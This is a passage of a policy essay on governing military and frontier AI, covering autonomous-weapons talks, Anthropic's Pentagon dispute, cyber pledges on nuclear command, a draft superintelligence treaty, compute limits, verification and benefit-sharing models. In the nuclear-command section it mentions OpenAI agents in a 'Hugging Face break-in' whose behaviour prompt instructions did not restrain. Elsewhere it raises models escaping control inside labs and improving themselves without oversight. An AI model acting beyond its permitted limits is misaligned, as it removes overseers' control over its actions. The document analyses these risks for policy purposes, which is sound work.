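Governments have discussed broader principles at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The two leading powers, the United States and China, both endorsed the call to action in The Hague in 2023, but their support has fallen at each summit since. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" and China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither power was among them. None of these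 documents was binding, so by refusing to sign, the two governments avoided little more than the embarrassment of breaking a commitment later.

Talks on a possible treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons on 5 September 2026. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. One Geneva foundation also named India and Israel among the main opponents of treaty negotiations, with Brazil, Ireland and Norway leading the effort to start them.

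Secretary-General António Guterres asked the convention's review conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding instrument. After five days and a night of talks, the conference agreed on 21 November to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026).

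The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Governments now have a definition and a drafting task, so "dead end" is a little harsh. But no army has to change anything before 2028, and Ukraine and Russia will have fielded several more generations of drones by then. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* celebrates a large majority in the General Assembly. That majority doesn't solve the problem, because a treaty without the main producers would leave out many of the weapons that matter most.

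Checking compliance with a treaty would also be difficult. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack on its own, and a software update can switch it between the two. Inspectors might verify physical limits more easily, such as a drone's range or the size of its warhead. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed tamper-evident records of each engagement. A state would keep the record secret but give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of it. If inspectors later investigated an attack, a changed record would no longer match its fingerprint. This could show whether an operator approved a particular strike, but not that the state had no unrecorded weapons in storage.

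### When a supplier asks for limits

Companies that supply military AI might impose limits that governments won't accept from each other. Anthropic tried this when it asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a firm out of defence work.

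The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

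The government's argument is serious because elected leaders answer for how a country fights, and a commander can't depend on a system that its maker might alter or withdraw during a war. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But a supplier needs some such ability to enforce its limits, because without a way to see or affect how customers use its product, it can only ask them to comply.

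The refusal doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in charge of weapons. Officials may have objected to the principle of a company's veto, and directive 3000.09 applies whatever the contract allows. Still, a Chinese planner would have little reason to count on American companies to restrain the American military. If one supplier insists on limits, the Pentagon can look for another, and other companies now know that doing so may hurt them.

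The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between Washington and the AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for safety controls, oversight teams and outside audits. Mahmood (2026) points out in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that the accord neither regulates autonomous weapons nor legally compels the companies to act.

### Cyber operations against nuclear command

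A pledge to leave nuclear command alone could be one sentence long. Each state would promise not to enter, alter or disrupt the networks that the other uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide on a response or order one. The United States and China have made no such public pledge. The closest equivalent is a set of voluntary norms that a UN expert group, including both countries and Russia, agreed in 2015. Under these norms, states shouldn't intentionally damage critical infrastructure in violation of their international obligations. The norms don't mention nuclear command or prohibit spying on it.

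Experts in the United States and China want something more specific. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American writer with a Chinese writer to discuss acceptable uses of AI in national security.

Espionage and preparation for an attack look alike because most of the work is the same. An intruder gets into the network, gains administrator privileges, maps the connected machines and installs a hidden way to return. A spy then uses this access to copy files, while an attacker could use it to delete them or send false data to a warning centre. An investigator who finds the hidden entrance can often tell what the intruder has done, but not what they would have done next.

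A pledge that banned only attacks would be almost impossible to verify before an attack took place. If it also banned intrusion for espionage, any intrusion would be a breach, whatever its purpose. That version would be clearer, but it would require states to give up much more. Intelligence agencies would lose a way of learning whether a rival is preparing to launch, which can reassure them when it isn't. They would have to rely more on satellites, intercepted radio signals and human sources.

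Both sides would also need to know which networks were off limits. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes American nuclear command as part of a wider national system that depends on land, air, sea, space and cyber systems. Some of these systems also direct conventional forces. An adversary could use a complete list of off-limits networks to choose targets, but without one a hacker might enter a nuclear network by mistake.

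States could instead protect broad categories, such as early-warning satellites and their ground stations, and separate nuclear systems from conventional ones where possible. The American plan to integrate nuclear command into joint command networks would connect the two more closely. In 2025, CNAS recommended investing in AI-enabled cyber and space defences, partly to reduce the risks of this entanglement.

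A military that took the pledge would start by removing any access it already had. It would then add the protected categories to its targeting rules, require a senior official to approve operations near them, and use technical controls to block AI agents from those networks, since OpenAI's agents' behavior in the Hugging Face break-in suggests that prompt instructions wouldn't be enough. Human approval wouldn't fully protect the defending side either. Experts interviewed for NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* were especially worried about AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security, such as sending an officer a convincing fake order.

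A pledge by the United States and China not to break into each other's networks would be easier to check than one about launch decisions, because each country could search its own networks for intruders without asking for access to the other's. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nobody got in, and a third country could imitate American or Chinese methods to provoke a quarrel. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 might at least give the accused country a chance to answer.

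Promises to limit cyber operations have had some effect before. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions by the following year, although the decline had begun before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of resuming. Private firms could see much of that activity because it targeted their customers, but they would see far less of an intrusion into a classified military network.

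### Building on AI diplomacy

In November 2026, researchers at Perry World House, a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project to find measures that could reduce nuclear risk through AI. They doubt that Cold War arms control can be rebuilt for three nuclear peers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's conference on the non-proliferation treaty ended without agreement. But interest in AI safety is growing, and they propose building on it.

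The researchers propose looking for steps, in both the short and the long term, that Beijing would support and that different political leaders in Washington could accept. They consider it too narrow to focus on an algorithm that launches missiles by itself. Governments find that scenario easy to disavow, though by the researchers' account none has formally committed to renouncing it. Most of the risk comes from how military organisations adopt AI, so agreements could cover how they test it, train people on it and fit it into their routines.

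The researchers think people overstate two common objections to such agreements: that AI changes too fast and that private companies control it. Armed forces absorb technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. Because the technology comes from companies, many of its standards and testing practices are already partly public, so negotiators can refer to them without exposing classified programmes.

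This argument is persuasive for nuclear command itself, where the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. It is less persuasive for cyber operations, where an attacker can use a new model as soon as it is available, even if the defender updates its equipment slowly. An agreement on testing could therefore last for years, while a list of permitted cyber tools would be out of date within months.

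Lonergan classifies most steps of this kind as *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps such as hotlines or notifications that reduce misunderstanding without limiting arms. She doesn't count the US-China dialogue of 2026 as arms control, because it has no enforcement or verification and leaves the balance of AI power unchanged. The dialogue can still be worthwhile, because a government that knows how its rival tests a warning system may be less likely to panic when the system fails.

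### Checking whether a pledge changes conduct

A negotiator or journalist can put the same questions to any military AI pledge:

- Which act does it forbid or require, in words a duty officer could follow?
- Would the state have wanted to do the forbidden thing anyway?
- Has anyone changed an order, a budget, a patrol route or a piece of equipment because of it?
- Who can suspend it in a crisis, and does the other side find out?
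- Could the rival notice a breach in time to respond?

| Pledge | Specific act? | Real cost to the state? | Could a rival notice a breach? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China statement on launch decisions | Only a launch without a human decision | Very little | No | Declaration |
| Resolution 80/23 | Publishing doctrine | Some secrecy | Yes, if nothing appears | Declaration that no nuclear-armed state voted for |
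| Directive 3000.09 | Reviewing new weapons | Delay and paperwork | Rarely | Changes conduct, but the Pentagon can rewrite it |
| Outcome of the conventional weapons talks | Drafting an instrument | None yet | Not applicable | Agreement to keep negotiating |
| Notice of anti-submarine exercises | Announcing dates and places | Some surprise | Usually | Proposal |
| Submarine sanctuaries | Staying out of a named area | Intelligence and wartime advantage | Ships and aircraft, yes; submarines, seldom | Proposal |
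| No entry into nuclear command networks | Staying out of named categories of network | Intelligence | Sometimes | Proposal |

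## Limiting the most capable systems and checking the limits

Limits on military use apply only after a developer has built a system, and by then one general model may be able to do dozens of military jobs. A model that finds bugs in commercial software can also look for weaknesses in a nuclear command network, and a navy could secretly adapt it to sort sonar recordings. Limits on development would prevent these uses by stopping the system from being built. They would also address a danger that military pledges don't cover, that a model might escape control inside the company building it.

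Inspectors may also find it easier to tell whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Once the model exists, inspectors would have to know what every copy is doing.

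A limit on general-purpose AI systems also delays their civilian benefits, so designers of such limits try to restrict only the most capable systems and leave existing ones in use.

### What to limit

| Limit on | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Large training runs, before they start | Better algorithms, and gains from letting a finished model compute for longer |
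| Chip stocks | Both training and running many copies | Hidden chips and more efficient new ones |
| Measured capability | Dangerous abilities, however the developer produced them | Abilities that tests don't reveal |
| Automated AI research | A feedback loop in which AI builds better AI | Progress by human researchers |
| All frontier development (a moratorium) | Every open route to a more capable general system | Secret projects |

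In principle, measured capability is the most sensible thing to limit. Finke imagines restrictions on systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large share of today's mental work, or carry out cyberattacks of a certain severity. But nobody has defined these levels in a way that developers couldn't get around. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but settle for limiting computation because a new model's abilities are hard to predict.

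In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure somewhere between the two. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests common limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. (*Pretraining loss* expresses the same thing in another way.) Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor a model's behaviour. Unlike a limit on computation, this kind of limit would take account of better algorithms as well as bigger training runs.

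Perplexity also has problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ a lot in what they can do. Davidmanheim objects in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes a simple comparison misleading. Measuring perplexity per character would fix that, but companies would also need a shared test, since OpenAI measured its models on its own code.

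Kaplan is most concerned about AI that improves itself without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Both steps provide information but set no limits, and a rival government might not believe the reports. But governments could hardly limit automated research without such measurements.

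### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The proposal by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, includes the full text of a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The treaty measures training in *operations*, the individual calculations that chips perform, and sets these thresholds:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
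- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- It bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations.

The ban's threshold is below the amount of computation used to train the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have banned its training. People could keep using older models, and the coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

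Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.) Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory and could cap annual production.

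The treaty also bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. In the most intrusive part of the plan, governments would enforce this ban by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that letting a few people control superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Tracking that many people seems feasible, but tracking everyone who could make a useful discovery would be much harder.

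If a country suspects a breach, it can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also request a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site. The host must allow access within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year. If sanctions and other pressure fail, countries may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

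Under this part of the draft, a suspicious government could find it easier to use force than to get an inspection, which is a serious flaw. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. But a country with credible evidence can attack a data centre without the council's approval, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. Removing the inspected country's veto would be an obvious improvement, though it would make the treaty harder to sign. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe between nuclear powers, for the same reasons that make Mutual Assured AI Malfunction doubtful.

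Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they suggest starting with declarations and hotlines.

### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that better algorithms reduce the training computation needed for a given capability by a factor of six each year. The estimate comes from putting many AI tests on one scale and comparing models' scores with the computation used to train them.

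Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and never changes that limit. The table shows how large a run would have been needed on the treaty's first day to produce the best model it permits later. It includes the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues assumed and the ninefold rate that Ho and colleagues found among the models with the best algorithms.

| Time since the limit began | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Ninefold a year |
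|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁶ |

At the sixfold rate, the limit is 216 times weaker after three years. To keep capability constant, negotiators would have to cut the limit to about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations, less than half the draft's threshold for reporting a run. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in about three and a half days. This is why the draft bans research and lets its technical body change the thresholds.

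Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of them. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ introduced now would, by about the middle of 2029, permit training runs equivalent to a 10²⁶ run today.

When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, an AI safety law, it called a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that relying on the higher threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

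The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because Ho and colleagues had suitable data on only three families of models. They give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Algorithms may also improve more slowly under a low limit, because many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

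But progress may have sped up since 2025. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs and better data can also lower loss, so algorithms aren't necessarily improving seven times faster. Negotiators would still be wrong to treat sixfold as an upper limit.

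### When the limits should end

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until the danger has passed, which could mean waiting for a long record of solved safety problems. In a July 2026 paper, Finke asks how governments could agree that the danger had passed. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a limit on computation, which they would raise in steps.

Past treaties offer little help. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and none specified achievements that would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. Finke therefore grades seven possible conditions for raising or ending the limit:

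| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
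| Conditions to be decided later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Accuracy means the condition is met only when the risks have fallen, even if companies try to game it. Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The order could change with governments' beliefs. If they feared AI more, they might accept more intrusion, as they did with nuclear inspections.

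Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but experts don't agree on what would count as enough. A council of scientists could decide, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by its decision. An absence of incidents is easier to observe, but it is weak evidence about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

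Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. The notice period is that long because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about the same time, and it is meant to let signatories stay ahead if an outsider starts catching up.

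The draft treaty requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters. That protects the other countries more than Finke's version does, but a government that feared being trapped might never join. Finke's version is easier to accept, but a government that wanted to resume racing could refuse every proposed condition for five years, then refuse the extension. Sixfold annual progress would also make a fixed computation limit almost 7,800 times weaker over those five years.

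### Checking the limits, from chips to hidden sites

**Locating chips.** Intelligence agencies can start with satellite images, electricity use and public announcements. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Governments could find the large sites within days or weeks using existing methods. They would need sales records, compulsory reporting and police powers to find the small ones.

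Inspectors could count chips by comparing serial numbers at each site with the owner's register and manufacturers' records. This is possible now because the supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Smuggled chips and China's growing domestic production would leave gaps in the count.

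Guards and cameras at the exits of large data centres could stop owners from secretly moving chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible in under two years, since most sites already have fences and cameras that both sides could monitor. Cameras inside would make it harder to add or modify chips. Similarly, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving missile factories.

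**Inspecting training.** Inspectors on site can read the code, rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. They can also require slow connections between chips, which would allow a data centre to run finished models but make large-scale training impractical with 2025 methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that could reduce the need for human inspectors, including network taps and power meters. If the power readings imply 100 units of computation but the declared jobs account for only 80, the owner has to explain the other 20.

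Remote checks need new technology because today's chips probably have weaknesses that would let an owner defeat built-in monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, plus more time to manufacture them or modify old chips. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

Checking what finished models are doing is the least developed step. The draft treaty could set this problem aside because the models that existed in August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Anthropic now reports that AI has begun to automate more of its own development. Inspectors under a treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to distinguish a model writing ordinary software from one improving its successor, and it's unclear how well they could.

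The draft relies on intelligence agencies, challenge inspections and whistleblowers to find hidden sites, and whistleblowers would be offered asylum. How much these methods need to detect depends on the limit. The table extends Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed to larger sites, though real clusters would probably be somewhat slower.

| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
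|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Probably poor | 4 months | 32 years |

A site that agencies might well miss could break the 10²⁴ limit in under two weeks. A 10²⁶ run would be much harder to hide, because it would take either a large site or years of work. Negotiators therefore have to choose between a low limit that is easier to break in secret and a high one that is easier to enforce but may permit dangerous models.

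*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computation. That seems right about the trend, but a run of 10²⁶ operations is still too large to conceal at a small site.

### Secrets, cheating and the leader's advantage

Companies and armed forces object that inspection would expose their secrets. The draft lets inspectors read code and data only under supervision, logs their access and forbids them to take storage devices away. Military data centres could rely more on automated checks. These protections are reasonable, but another clause weakens them by requiring the technical body to pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. An American company submitting a training run for approval would have to assume that Chinese officials might see the details. The approved list of techniques would limit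 the damage, since a company couldn't use its newest secret method in the run. Secrets would be safer still if inspectors reported only whether a run complied.

Another objection is that a single hidden project could win the race while everyone else kept the agreement. Scher and colleagues reply that a large project needs many chips and skilled people, any of whom might report it, and that other countries could intervene before it finished. This is fairly convincing for a project that depends on scale, but less so for a small team looking for a better algorithm. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. They also admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. Whether an agreement can survive that depends partly on how much a cheat would gain before being discovered.

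Chinese officials might also object that a limit would freeze America's lead. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, list giving up that lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Both concerns have some basis. A limit would stop American companies from pulling further ahead, and Chinese laboratories could catch up on any model small enough to be legal. But the United States would keep the more powerful models it had already trained and more chips to run them on, and China couldn't legally train equivalents. The draft offers China an equal vote and equal rights of inspection, which would give it power over the rules but wouldn't remove the American advantage.

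## Working out whether shared benefits can buy restraint

A limit that froze America's lead in AI would require China to give up more than the United States would, so China would probably want something in return. Whether any compensation could suit both governments depends on what each expects to gain from racing.

### The price of standing aside

This example is invented, not taken from the published models. Two states are racing to build very advanced AI. The winner gains 100 and the loser loses 40. Each state spends 10 on the race and, because both are hurrying, faces a further expected loss of 10 from disaster. If the laggard drops out, the leader wins and still spends 10, but it has no reason to hurry, so the expected loss from disaster disappears.

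Suppose the laggard has a 20% chance of winning. Its expected payoff is −32 if it races and −40 if it stands aside, so it will stand aside for a share of at least 8. The leader's expected payoff is 52 from a race and 90 (100 − 10) from an unopposed win, so it will offer up to 38. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of the laggard winning.

| Laggard's chance | What the laggard expects from racing | Least it accepts | What the leader expects from racing | Most it offers |
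|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 40 − 20 = −32 | 8 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 − 20 = 52 | 38 |
| 30% | 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 − 20 = −18 | 22 | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 − 20 = 38 | 52 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 10 | 50 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 10 | 80 |

The range is always 30 wide, because the two states together save 30 when the laggard stands aside. The laggard saves its spending of 10, and each state avoids an expected disaster loss of 10. A stronger laggard can demand more, but this doesn't change the width of the range. A laggard with less than about a 14% chance of winning would stand aside without being offered anything.

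Sharing can also change how much the leader has to offer. If the leader shares technology that raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, the range of acceptable packages moves from 8–38 to 22–52. A package worth 15 would have been enough at 20%, but at 30% the laggard would do better to take the technology and race. The leader could avoid this by offering a package worth between 22 and 38, which is acceptable at either chance, or by sharing things that don't help in the race.

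The benefits needed to secure restraint also depend on how bad it is to lose. If James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would protect the loser's territory and government, the loss might be 10 instead of 40. A laggard with a 20% chance of winning would then settle for 2.

These sums value a guaranteed benefit the same as a gamble with the same average payoff. Most governments would probably prefer the guarantee, which would make a deal easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling all of them. It suggests that the United States and China could, in principle, agree to share while neither knows who will win, but once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to agree.

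### Why a deal in that range can still fail

Suppose the two states in the illustration agree that the leader will pay the laggard 20 in yearly instalments. They then face a commitment problem. The leader keeps working while the laggard stays out, and after a few years the laggard's chance of winning a renewed race has fallen to 10%. The laggard would now stand aside without payment, so the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and may ask for the full 20 at the start. But once it has the money, racing still gives it −32 and standing aside −40, so it races.

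Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a harder version of the leader's promise. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find two obstacles, which also apply to a promise to keep paying. The first is that the government may become far more powerful, so a penalty that matters to it today may look trivial later. The second is that its aims may change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

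Most of the usual ways to make a promise believable work badly under these conditions. Breaking a public promise damages a state's reputation, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking one made to an adversary, and a dominant state may not care what others think. Spending money up front to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

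Patell and Guest are more hopeful about escrow. The leader would deposit assets, which it would get back if it kept its promise and lose if it didn't. In the illustration, a leader that still owed 20 would keep paying if it had more than 20 in escrow. A promise to pay is easier to secure this way than a promise not to dominate the world, because the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination, and somebody would have to keep it out of the leader's reach.

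The leader could also try to make a breach impossible by building only AI that can't or won't help to attack other countries. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Rivals would have to check the known systems and be confident that there were no secret ones. Ordinary research by a harmless system could still lead to new weapons, and the system might help to build a successor without the same limits.

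But a rival may not need complete reassurance. It may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain one first, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Patell and Guest point out that restraint then only has to reduce the rival's fear enough to prevent an attack, and perhaps only until the rival catches up.

### Paying in technology

Stafford and Trager propose paying the laggard with something that preserves its ability to race. They model a contest between two states that lasts for an unknown number of rounds. Each round goes as follows:

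1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery. It also has a separate chance of causing a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew may turn out to be *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries this will take. The contest ends when one of them gets there.
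4. If nobody has, the state that is ahead can share some, all or none of the knowledge that the other lacks.

Each discovery produces a fixed benefit in every later round. A state that has it alone gets the whole benefit, and if both have it, they get half each. Every failure harms both states by the same amount, whoever caused it. In each round after one state first reaches transformative AI, that state gets a further benefit and the other suffers a loss. Shared discoveries carry no risk of failure, because the leader has already tried them.

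If neither state responds to the other's past actions, they race until one wins or falls so far behind that it drops out. They can avoid this with a deal in which the laggard does no research and the leader, each time it makes a discovery, hands over one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, transformative AI, for itself. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard ever does research, the deal ends for good and they do what they would have done without it, which is usually to race. Game theorists call this punishment a *grim trigger*.

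The deal can hold where payments fail because the laggard never falls further behind, so its threat to resume racing is as strong after ten rounds of sharing as it was at the start. The deal also saves money, since the two states no longer make the same discoveries separately, and it prevents the failures that the laggard's research would have caused.

Stafford and Trager find some cases in which paying money and sharing technology both work, and others in which only money does. Only technology works in some cases where ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. With money, the laggard can tell roughly when the leader will be far enough ahead to stop paying, and would start racing just before then. The leader would expect this and stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so the deal would fail from the first day.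 Access to a model over the internet, without the knowledge of how it works, would probably have the same weakness, because the laggard would learn little that helped it to race.

The deal restrains only the laggard. The leader carries on, builds transformative AI and stops sharing, and the laggard has agreed in advance to lose. A government might accept this if losing meant a smaller share of world markets, but would be much less likely to if it expected to lose its independence. The deal also does not address the risk that the leader loses control of the AI it builds.

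### How far behind the laggard can be

Stafford and Trager work through a numerical case in which a payoff in the next round is worth 95% of the same payoff now (a discount factor of 0.95). A state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. A discovery is worth 0.9 a round. Winning is worth 1 a round and losing is worth −4.

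| Gap, in discoveries | Would the laggard keep the deal? | Would the leader keep it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

In this example, sharing benefits buys restraint only when the gap is two. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and at three or more, the leader is too safe to bother sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". With some other numbers, sharing works at more than one size of gap.

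They then reduce the penalty for losing from 4 a round to 1 and leave everything else the same. The laggard would now keep the deal however large or small the gap, but the leader never would.

A rough calculation shows why. At this discount factor, a payoff of 1 per round forever is worth about 20 now. A leader that withholds one discovery keeps the half of the benefit it would have shared, worth 0.45 per round, or up to about 9 in total. But it also restarts the race, which it might lose. If the loser gets −4 per round, the leader could end up with −80 instead of 20, and that risk is enough to keep it sharing when the gap is small. If the loser gets only −1 per round, the worst outcome is −20, and the leader prefers to take the chance.

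This complicates the argument for benefit-sharing. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when the loser does less badly. In Stafford and Trager's case, making defeat less painful destroys the deal, because the leader shares only out of fear of defeat. The results differ partly because ordinary discoveries are valuable in Stafford and Trager's model, so a laggard will do research even with almost no hope of winning. An American government confident that its nuclear weapons would protect it from a Chinese superintelligence might therefore be less willing to share.

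If ordinary discoveries are worth little enough, a laggard that is far behind either drops out by itself or accepts a deal. If they are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the gap between leader and laggard.

These results are hard to apply to real countries. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure a unit of knowledge, so nobody can say whether an American lead of about seven months is one step or five. They suggest that a real agreement could avoid this problem by having the leader share all its research up to a certain date or release particular results on a schedule.

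The results come from a July 2022 draft labelled "Preliminary". The Centre for the Governance of AI posted the draft, and its page for the paper lists no journal version. The order of the effects is easy to follow and seems sound, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

### When either side can hide its work

In the main model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also tried two versions in which one of them can't.

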